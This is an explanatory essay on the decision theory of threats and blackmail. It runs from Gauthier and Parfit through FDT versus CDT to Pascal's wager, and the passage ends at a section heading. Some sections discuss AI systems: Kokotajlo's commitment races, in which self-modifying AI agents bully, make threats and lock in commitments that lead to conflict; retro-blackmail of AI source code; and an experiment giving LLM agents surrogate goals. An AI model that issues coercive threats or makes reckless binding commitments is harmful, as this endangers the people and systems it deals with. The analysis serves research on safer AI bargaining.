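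Failed threats don't pass this test. Gauthier imagined two neighbours who share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he does. If he stops anyway and she carries out her threat, she has no usable lane. If she had said nothing, she would at worst have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. The threat leaves her worse off than silence would have, so she has no reason to carry it out. In N's case, silence would at worst have led to a loss of 100, and retaliation makes the loss 110.

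Gauthier therefore concluded that carrying out an ordinary failed threat is irrational, and that a rational person who knows this cannot sincerely make the threat. He admitted that this was "somewhat embarrassing", since it would mean his own defence of deterrence was mistaken. MacIntosh argues in a later paper, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, that both of Gauthier's theories have problems.

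The risk of refusing a threat depends on which theory the threatener follows. A threatener who accepts the 1984 argument will punish a refusal even if doing so also hurts him, so p, the chance of harm after a refusal, is high. If he accepts the 1994 argument, he will usually back down, and p is low. The victim can seldom find out which argument the threatener accepts.

### Parfit's threat-fulfiller and threat-ignorer

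Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, agreed that people can benefit from being disposed to carry out their threats, but denied that this makes carrying them out rational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he has made himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him. He threatens to set off the bomb unless the other person works for him. His power over her is limited, because she would have no reason to give in if he made her life not worth living.

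She can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who disregards threats whatever the consequences. Once he sees this, he has nothing to gain by threatening her. Each disposition benefits the person who has it because the other person can see it.

But suppose he makes one more threat by mistake. If she ignores it, the bomb will kill them both. Parfit held that it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer but that it would still be irrational to ignore this threat. She benefited from having the disposition, but acting on it now would only kill her. Ignoring the threat is also irrational under Gauthier's 1994 test, because death would leave her worse off than if she had never made the commitment.

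Parfit supported his view with a story about an armed robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but nobody would call the man's behaviour under its influence rational just because it was useful.

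Gauthier's 1994 paper answered an objector with similar views, who he said might be Parfit. Gauthier conceded that a theory can consistently imply that it is sometimes rational to make yourself irrational. But he argued that such a theory is self-defeating, because people who always do what is rational according to it will achieve less of what they want. Parfit replied that the theory can be right both that you should acquire a disposition, because having it will be good for you, and that some of the resulting acts will be bad for you.

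On both views, a person can prepare for threats by visibly becoming someone who won't give in. The views are less encouraging for someone who does this and is threatened anyway.

### Whoever visibly commits first wins

A commitment to ignore threats mirrors a commitment to carry them out. The next table shows this for a state that demands territory from another, with the target's payoff first and the threatener's second. If the target hands over the territory, it loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. If neither side has committed, they bargain and split the territory equally. If the threatener carries out the punishment, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 20.

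| | Threatener stays flexible | Threatener commits to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Target stays flexible | −5, 5 | −10, 10 |
| Target commits to refuse | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |

If the threatener commits first and the target sees it, the target's best response is to hand over all the territory. If the target visibly commits first, the threatener's best response is to drop the demand. If both commit, the threatener carries out the punishment and both lose heavily.

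The American economist Thomas Schelling made this central to his work on bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", a line Patell and Guest quote in a 2026 paper on restraint. Having fewer options can be an advantage, because the other side has to adjust to whatever you can no longer change. In the game of Chicken, the usual illustration, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it and can still swerve.

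Each side may have to decide whether to commit without knowing if the other already has. On these payoffs, the target should commit only if it thinks the chance that the threatener has already committed is below about 5% (1 in 19). The threatener would lose less if both sides committed, so it can commit if it thinks the chance that the target already has is below 20%. If the target would lose 1,000 from the punishment instead of 100, its limit falls to about 0.5%. A target facing an enormous threat therefore needs to be very sure of committing first, and two nuclear powers would both be in this position.

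### Commitment races

If the side that commits first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how this could go wrong between agents who choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputations. So whichever agent commits first can control the others.

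Which commitment counts as "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it chooses, not necessarily on which commitment was made earlier. An agent that has learned of a commitment will adjust to it, while one that hasn't may make a conflicting commitment. Schelling noted that ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining because a threat cannot influence someone who never learns of it.

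Rushing to commit is dangerous because agents that commit early do so before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide, purely to protect themselves, to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which divides the gains to maximise the product of the two sides' shares. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet, and each judges by its own standard that the other is demanding too much. Neither can back down, so they fight.

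One objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this and wait. Kokotajlo replies that all the agents would be better off if everyone waited, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Another objection is that destructive fights over threats are rare among people today. He answers that software can bind itself by rewriting its own code, which a person cannot do, and that some AI systems might have less to fear from retaliation. He also notes that people do make brutal threats, especially where no government keeps order. Kokotajlo says he is not certain that the problem is big, and he gives no estimate of how often such races would end in disaster.

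### How often nuclear threats succeed

States with nuclear weapons can inflict almost any punishment, so their record is a rough test of whether power produces obedience. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them do something or undo what they have done. Successful deterrence is hard to count because nothing happens, while compellent threats leave more evidence.

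In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied just over 200 military threats of this kind made between 1918 and 2001. States with nuclear weapons got what they demanded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for states without them. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more successful. They argue that targets don't believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over an ordinary dispute, because international condemnation and other consequences would be too damaging to the attacker. In the compliance condition, H is enormous but p is close to zero.

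Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a different conclusion in the same year. He looked at 52 pairings of opposing states in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Kroenig counted who came out ahead in a crisis, whether or not anyone had made an explicit demand, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann counted explicit demands, including many against states without nuclear weapons.

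Counting explicit threats can also miss some of a nuclear power's successes, because a weak state may give in before anyone makes a threat. The recorded cases would then contain an unusually large share of stubborn targets. The one-fifth success rate is therefore poor evidence of how much influence nuclear weapons give a state overall, but better evidence that a state cannot get whatever it wants simply by pointing out how much damage it could do.

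### Why an overwhelming power finds it hard to reassure

Low credibility and weak assurance are two explanations for these failures. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if the person also believes that stopping will keep him safe. Sechser argued in 2010 that strong states have particular trouble giving this assurance, because a target that gives in to a much stronger neighbour has to worry that the neighbour will come back with another demand.

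Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with Western governments. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. The intervention, whatever its merits, made it harder for other governments to believe later promises of safety.

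Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine an extreme case of this problem. They suppose that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to let it dominate every other country, though they consider it far from clear that this is possible. A rival that expected this might start a war while it still could. The American government would then want to promise never to use its new power to destroy other states, but it is unclear whether anyone should believe that promise.

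They identify two obstacles. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that later becomes far more powerful, and the people in charge may change or may want different things once domination is within reach.

As a result, most of the usual ways of showing good faith fail. Spending money to show goodwill proves little, because an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from preventing an early war and so would willingly spend as much. The same is true of money it must spend later whatever it does. A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it would put the government's reputation at risk. But voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to a foreign rival and wins, and other countries may no longer be able to punish a dominant power.

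Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word and recover if it kept it. But the deposit would have to be worth more than world domination. The strongest assurance would be to make the abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems, and a rival would also need proof that no secret system existed elsewhere.

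Rivals don't need complete reassurance, however. Suppose a rival counts a preventive war as a loss of 40 and its own destruction as a loss of 100. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being destroyed if it waits is above 40%. If it is certain that the United States will achieve dominance and 70% sure that the United States would abuse that dominance, it should attack. If it instead thinks there is a 60% chance that dominance is possible and a 60% chance that the United States would achieve it if so, the overall risk falls to about 25%, and it should wait. Patell and Guest therefore think that several modest measures together might be enough in realistic conditions.

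Any such measures have to be visible. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies people who make promises when others cannot tell how tightly they are bound. In one example, a company borrows from an investor, who can seize its assets if it doesn't repay. A company known to have assets of 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50% interest, and it attracts an investment of 0.5. One known to have assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20%, and it attracts 0.2. If the investor can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with, both kinds get the worse deal, because the poor company would copy any better offer from the rich one and then default. So a powerful agent with sincere but invisible scruples may get no more trust than one with none. Li's result concerns a single deal and depends on an assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers. Earlier economists who studied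 repeated dealings found that private information about commitment does affect the terms.

### Surrogate goals

Some researchers have looked for a way to make failed threats less harmful without stopping anyone from making them. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to direct threats against the agent at something harmless to the person it represents. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business rival, Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob has told his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses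 and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the table above, this would change the target's payoff from −100 to 0 when both sides commit, but the agent would still behave as if it were −100. The threatener has no reason to resist the change because its own prospects stay the same, whereas a commitment to refuse every threat would worsen them.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener would burn money instead, and another with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They wanted a model to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as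 it had originally given in to the real one. They measured this by sampling 20 answers per scenario.

They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, so that the model learned to answer both kinds of threat alike;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model decided whether a message contained a money-burning threat, translated it into the corresponding real threat, and answered the translation in a fresh conversation;
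- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, which makes sense because it leaves messages without a money-burning threat unchanged. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they did not.

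The models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026. They included a preview version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5, which the researchers had fine-tuned two years earlier. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

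By default, the models also responded oddly to threats. Some seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions before they could test anything, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an AI agent would handle threats without them.

It also did not include a threatener who could choose what to threaten. Alice will switch to threatening to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent really minds it, and even then she has no reason to prefer it. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal and threatened the advertisements anyway, his agent would be more likely to refuse, and Bob would suffer the harm that the goal was meant to prevent.

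## A blackmailer who can predict the victim

A commitment to refuse threats deters only threateners who know about it. A blackmailer who could predict how people respond would know without being told, and would approach only those who were going to pay. The victim's theory of rational choice therefore matters against such a blackmailer, even in a single encounter with no reputation at stake.

### Mechanical blackmail

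*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program starts, she cannot stop it, and it stops only if the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict the victim perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then sends the victim a letter explaining all this. The problem is whether the victim should pay after receiving the letter.

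Like the blackmailer in Ellsberg's game, this one would rather not punish a refusal, but the program forces her to. In the compliance condition, p is 1 and q is 0, so the victim can buy protection worth $1,000,000 for $1,000.

A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays because the program is already running and paying will stop it. One who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays because, given the letter, paying would be much better news than refusing. The blackmailer sends them the letter because their payment is predictable. Both would have been better off as people who refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

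Yudkowsky and Soares propose replacing both theories with functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's model of her, so she refuses to pay.

### Why an FDT agent refuses

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and they think it also holds between an accurate predictor and the person she predicts. To know what the victim will do, the blackmailer has to work out where the victim's reasoning leads, so her prediction and the victim's act both depend on the same procedure.

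Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green leaves the other pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives an example based on Newcomb's problem. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing in her reasoning could have affected the prediction.

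The three theories differ in what an agent treats as changing when it imagines acting differently. Under EDT, everything correlated with the act changes. Under CDT, only the act's effects change. Under FDT, only what depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure changes.

An FDT agent who receives the blackmail letter therefore compares two situations. If her procedure leads her to pay, the blackmailer will have predicted this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer will have predicted that and left her alone, and she loses nothing. She prefers to lose nothing, so she refuses.

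In the second situation, no letter arrived, even though the agent is holding it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence but deny that the agent believes she can change the past. In their view, imagining a different decision while keeping an accurate prediction unchanged is like imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never sends the letter to an FDT agent.

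The same reasoning leads an FDT agent to keep some promises that a purely self-interested CDT agent would break. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an example of Parfit's in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert. She is very good at detecting lies, and she will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. CDT and EDT agents would gain nothing by paying after the ride, like Gauthier's farmer who is moving to Florida, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver takes the agent to the city.

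### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

No real blackmailer predicts perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay, but mistakes an agent who would refuse for a payer 0.09% of the time. A payer loses $1,000 for certain, while a refuser loses $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the FDT agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%. A refuser would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

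The blackmailer might also mistake payers for refusers. Suppose that she threatens refusers with probability e and payers with probability 1 − e, and that the program carries out every threat the victim refuses. With H for the harm and c for the demand, refusing is the better policy when

e × H < (1 − e) × c

Rearranging gives

**e < c / (c + H)**

With the figures above, the limit is 1 in 1,001.

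| Chance of error (e) | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 0.09% | $999.10 | $900 |
| 0.11% | $998.90 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 |

So an FDT agent should pay a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, taking one box has the higher average payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Refusing blackmail has the higher average payoff only if the predictor is much more accurate than that, because a victim who is threatened by mistake and refuses loses a thousand times the payment.

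The limit on e shrinks as the threatened harm grows. If the harm is $1 billion and the demand is still $1,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. For any fixed chance of error, a large enough finite harm makes paying better, so FDT does not protect against enormous threats in general. It protects better against blackmailers who demand a lot relative to the harm they threaten. If the demand is $100,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses as long as e is below about 9%.

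These limits also assume that the blackmailer predicts each person's response before deciding whom to threaten. She gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each person who refuses, so if fewer than 1 person in 1,001 would refuse, she profits on average by threatening everyone. Being one of the few who would refuse then doesn't prevent the threat, so an FDT agent who knows this pays. The agent would also pay a blackmailer who had committed to threatening everyone regardless of her predictions. Mechanical blackmail favours the victim in the race to commit first because the blackmailer adapts to the victim's way of deciding.

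### The termite letter

CDT agents resist a different scheme, known as XOR blackmail after the logical term for "exactly one of two". Levinstein and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. The letter says that he knows whether she has termites and has written to her only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay.

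Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. Someone who would pay gets the letter only if she has no termites, and someone who would refuse gets it only if she has them.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Both policies leave the homeowner with the same chance of termites. The paying policy costs $990 more, which is the $1,000 payment multiplied by the 99% chance of having to make it. (Levinstein and Soares's formula gives $11,000 for payers, because it charges them even when no letter comes.)

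Once the letter arrives, an EDT agent pays anyway. If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites and has lost only $1,000, whereas refusing would make her sure that she has them. Paying is therefore much better news, although it has no effect on whether she has termites. Before the letter came, she would have preferred to commit to refusing, since that policy has the lower average loss.

Defenders of EDT often reply to such cases that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing new from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence fails here, because the EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already expects to pay. A predictor who knows how she decides can keep taking her money by sending her good news.

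CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent refuses because paying cannot make the termites go away. The FDT agent refuses because her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. The letter is not a threat by Nozick's baseline test, since the sender will not make her worse off if she refuses.

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Payers still gain nothing by paying, since they had no termites. In mechanical blackmail, payers who receive the letter also do far better than refusers who receive it, but refusing is much harder to defend there because the payment prevents the harm.

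### Refusing after the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, but will keep it if you pay $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", because you are already being blackmailed.

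If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only when the chance of error is below about one in a million. A commenter on Schwarz's review likewise argued in 2022 that FDT agents pay a fallible blackmailer when the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed, but replied that the blackmailer could still be reliable enough for an FDT agent to refuse; his objection requires only one such case.

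MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you know for certain the outcome of each option, you should choose the option with the best outcome. The victim holding the letter knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

In his best-known example, which has no blackmailer, the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. She can see a bomb in the left box, and she will burn to death if she takes that box. Taking the right box costs her very little. A predictor who has since died put the bomb in the left box because he expected her to take the right one. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death, unless she values her life at more than a trillion trillion times the cost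 of the right box.

Defenders of FDT reply that looking only at the unlucky victim is misleading. With a perfect predictor, nobody who would refuse gets the letter, and with a nearly perfect one, hardly any would-be refusers do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if it is rational to bind yourself to refuse, it should also be rational to behave as though you had. They find it strange to call a theory correct if you would hope your own children never believed it.

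Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents may often do better on average but denies that this is the right test. He would judge agents by how well they choose in the situations they face, however those situations came about, and by that test CDT agents usually do better. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

In one well-known reply, a user called dxu on the forum LessWrong questions whether the victim knows that she is real. The blackmailer has to predict the victim's response before deciding whether to send the letter, so the person reading it may exist only in that prediction. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real. The reply is more plausible if the blackmailer uses a simulation so detailed that the simulated victim has the same thoughts as the real one. Even then, refusing saves $1,000 if she is simulated and costs an extra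 $999,000 if she is real. If she weighs only those two effects, she should refuse only if she is more than 99.9% sure that she is simulated.

Schwarz also thinks people can get the benefits of refusing blackmail without FDT. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will rationally refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. A commenter objected that this confuses goals with strategies, since a theory of choice is supposed to help people achieve the goals they already have. But Schwarz's example does show that a record of escaping blackmail is weak evidence for FDT, since proud CDT agents could have the same record.

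### Whether FDT agents do better overall

For any theory of choice, someone could reward everyone who rejects it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) does worse than a rival theory, though they have no formal definition of fairness.

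In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz questions this restriction with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem, but those who would take one box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair because the demon rewards behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference between the two problems, since in both the demon favours people with a certain disposition.

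A spiteful gang that attacked people because they were known to refuse blackmail would present the same difficulty. Whether a disposition to refuse helps someone depends on how common such gangs are compared with blackmailers who avoid refusers. Refusing seems more likely to help than to hurt, because blackmailers have an ordinary motive to avoid people who won't pay, while the gang gains only satisfaction. But that is a judgement about the world, which decision theory cannot settle.

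Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, look for a fault in CDT that does not depend on anyone rewarding a rival theory. They describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each and lets the buyer buy at most one. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since she filled at least one box, the buyer must think one has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses 25 cents on average.

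Unlike a blackmail victim, this buyer could have kept his money by walking away. Because he loses money voluntarily, other people have a reason to seek him out. The example is evidence against CDT, but it does not favour FDT over EDT, since an EDT agent also declines to buy.

### When two procedures count as the same

MacAskill also objects that FDT is deeply indeterminate. An FDT agent has to know whether a predictor's method depends on her decision procedure, and often no fact seems to settle this. Levinstein and Soares treat a guess based on eye colour as independent of the agent's reasoning. But they say a reliable appointment book listing where someone will be does depend on that person's reasoning, even if whoever consults the book knows nothing about how the person thinks.

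A blackmailer might use something in between. She could start with the victim's age and income, then add how he responded to earlier threats, and then his letters and diaries. The profile gradually becomes a model of how he thinks, with no obvious point at which it starts to depend on his decision procedure. Yet he should refuse if the prediction depends on that procedure, and otherwise pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000.

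Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. The change is then less abrupt, because a cruder profile can be treated as a higher chance of error. With these payoffs, though, refusing makes sense only against a blackmailer who hardly ever mistakes a refuser for a payer. A human victim would seldom have good reason to believe that someone working from a profile makes this mistake so rarely. Software is a more realistic target, since a blackmailer who has a copy of a program can run it to see what it does.

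A related problem is that FDT can require an agent to suppose something impossible. If her procedure in fact pays, then to consider refusing she must suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different answer. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossible supposition. It would follow both that the blackmailer would threaten an agent who refuses and that the blackmailer would not, so the agent would have no basis for choosing.

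Yudkowsky and Soares consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that the conjecture could not be false. They still say that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is working out which things depend on a decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares also concede that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough. They think the right answers are clear without one in simple cases like mechanical blackmail.

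Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is possible. This would give the same result in mechanical blackmail and avoid a stranger consequence of supposing something about FDT in general. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so on Schwarz's reading it tells him to have them. Critics reply that the father's choice cannot have been the same, because the father's existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answers that the man only needs some reason to think the choices were the same. The dispute is hard to resolve without an agreed account of what makes two decisions the same.

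### A theory of commitments

Both sides agree that a victim who can bind herself in advance should commit to refusing. This suggests a compromise in which people use FDT to choose their commitments and CDT or EDT to judge which acts are rational. A victim who refuses after getting the letter by bad luck would then be acting irrationally on a commitment that was rational to make, much like Parfit's threat-ignorer.

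Schwarz's account of binding fits this compromise. Someone who has bound herself makes no decision when the time comes, because she is carrying out her earlier plan like an automaton. Her refusal therefore cannot show that a rational person would choose to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division and want to call an act rational if the agent would have committed to it in advance, whether or not she did.

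The compromise also has a practical weakness. In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Alexander Pruss (2015) points out that a policy is of little use if the agent can drop it when the threat arrives. A CDT agent who has only resolved to refuse will want to give in once she gets the letter, and a blackmailer who foresees this will still threaten her.

Pruss's solution is to imagine that people can make outcomes worse for themselves but never better. Suppose a victim builds a robot that will hurt him by the equivalent of $1,200,000 if he pays a blackmailer who can predict him. Paying $1,000 would now cost him $1,201,000, so he prefers to refuse and lose $1,000,000. He could make himself pay by attaching an even larger punishment to refusing, but he would then lose $1,201,000 instead of $1,000,000. Removing the first punishment would help him, but he can't, so the robot would not work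 if it had an off switch. Promises might work in a similar way if breaking one makes a person's life go worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an FDT agent needs no such device. Even after the letter arrives, she believes that a procedure that gave in at this point would attract more blackmail, so she doesn't want to switch to CDT even for a moment. If people could come to think this way, they would keep to their policy after a threat arrived. But they would have to believe that refusing is still the right choice at that point, and according to the compromise it is not.

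*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes retro-blackmail, in which the blackmailer predicts an AI system's behavior from its original source code, even if the system has since rewritten itself. A CDT system will commit to refusing anyone who studies it from now on, because the commitment deters them. But it concludes that committing now can't affect a prediction based on its earlier code, so it remains vulnerable to blackmailers who have a copy of that code. An FDT system reasons that its earlier version would have considered the same question and reached the same conclusion, so it commits to refusing those blackmailers too.

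Someone who accepts the compromise therefore has to say which commitments count. If only commitments that will have good effects from now on count, the compromise loses the protection against retro-blackmail that FDT was supposed to provide. If the agent should also keep the commitments she would have wanted in place before the prediction, she will refuse a retro-blackmailer even though committing now cannot cause him to leave her alone. A causal decision theorist will object to making that commitment for the same reason Schwarz objects to refusing once the letter has arrived.

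## Pascal's wager: an infinite reward for obedience

A blackmailer can inflict only a finite loss, which the victim can weigh against the cost of paying. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) considered a reward that would outweigh any finite loss. In a short passage of the *Pensées*, a collection of notes published after his death, he argued that anyone who thinks God might exist should try to believe in him, because God may reward believers with eternal happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008) calls the passage almost the first use of decision theory in history.

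### What Pascal asks for

Pascal is writing for someone who cannot settle by reasoning whether God exists. Such a person might prefer not to bet, but Pascal replies that "you must wager. It is not optional." Someone who puts the question aside still lives as if there were no God. When Pascal's imaginary opponent protests that he is so made that he cannot believe, Pascal tells him to do what believers do, such as take holy water and have masses said, until belief follows.

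Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, takes "wagering for God" to mean adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death, so nobody wins by wagering briefly or intermittently. A common objection is that people cannot choose what to believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* considers this objection both irrelevant and questionable. People can at least choose whether to go to church and whose company to keep.

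The next table shows the choice with invented figures. A secular life counts as 0, and the pleasures lost in a religious life count as −10.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | −10 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 |

The first entry is ∞ rather than ∞ − 10 because subtracting a finite number from ∞ leaves ∞. Pascal likewise wrote that adding one to infinity does not increase it.

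Let g be the chance that God exists and rewards those who wager for him. Wagering lowers the chance of missing the reward from 1 to 1 − g, so p − q in the compliance condition equals g. Wagering is better if g × ∞ exceeds 10, which it does for any g above zero.

### Three arguments in one passage

In "The Logic of Pascal's Wager" (1972), the philosopher Ian Hacking found three arguments in Pascal's text. The first is that wagering on God dominates not wagering, meaning that it is at least as good whatever the facts are, and better in some cases. Pascal wrote, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If that is right, nobody needs to estimate how likely God is to exist. But in the table, wagering is worse by 10 if God does not exist. Pascal answered that a believer would become honest, humble and a good friend, and so would be better off even in this life. People who would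 enjoy a secular life more can reasonably disagree.

The second argument Hacking identifies in Pascal is the argument from expectation. Pascal now allows that wagering on God means giving something up, and he supposes that God is as likely to exist as not. At even odds, staking one life to win two is a fair bet, and staking one to win three is a good one, because the expected return is 1.5 lives. An eternity of happiness is a far better prize than three lives. The argument is weak because it assumes even odds, and not knowing whether a claim is true doesn't make it 50% likely.

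The third argument, which Hacking called dominating expectation, does not assume even odds. Pascal says one should give everything when there is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". Even if the chance that God exists is one in a million, wagering has infinite expected utility, because a millionth of ∞ is still ∞. Philosophers usually mean this argument by "Pascal's wager". Hájek gives it three premises: rationality requires everyone to give God's existence some positive probability, the table is correct, and rationality requires people to maximise expected utility.

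### Adding an infinite hell

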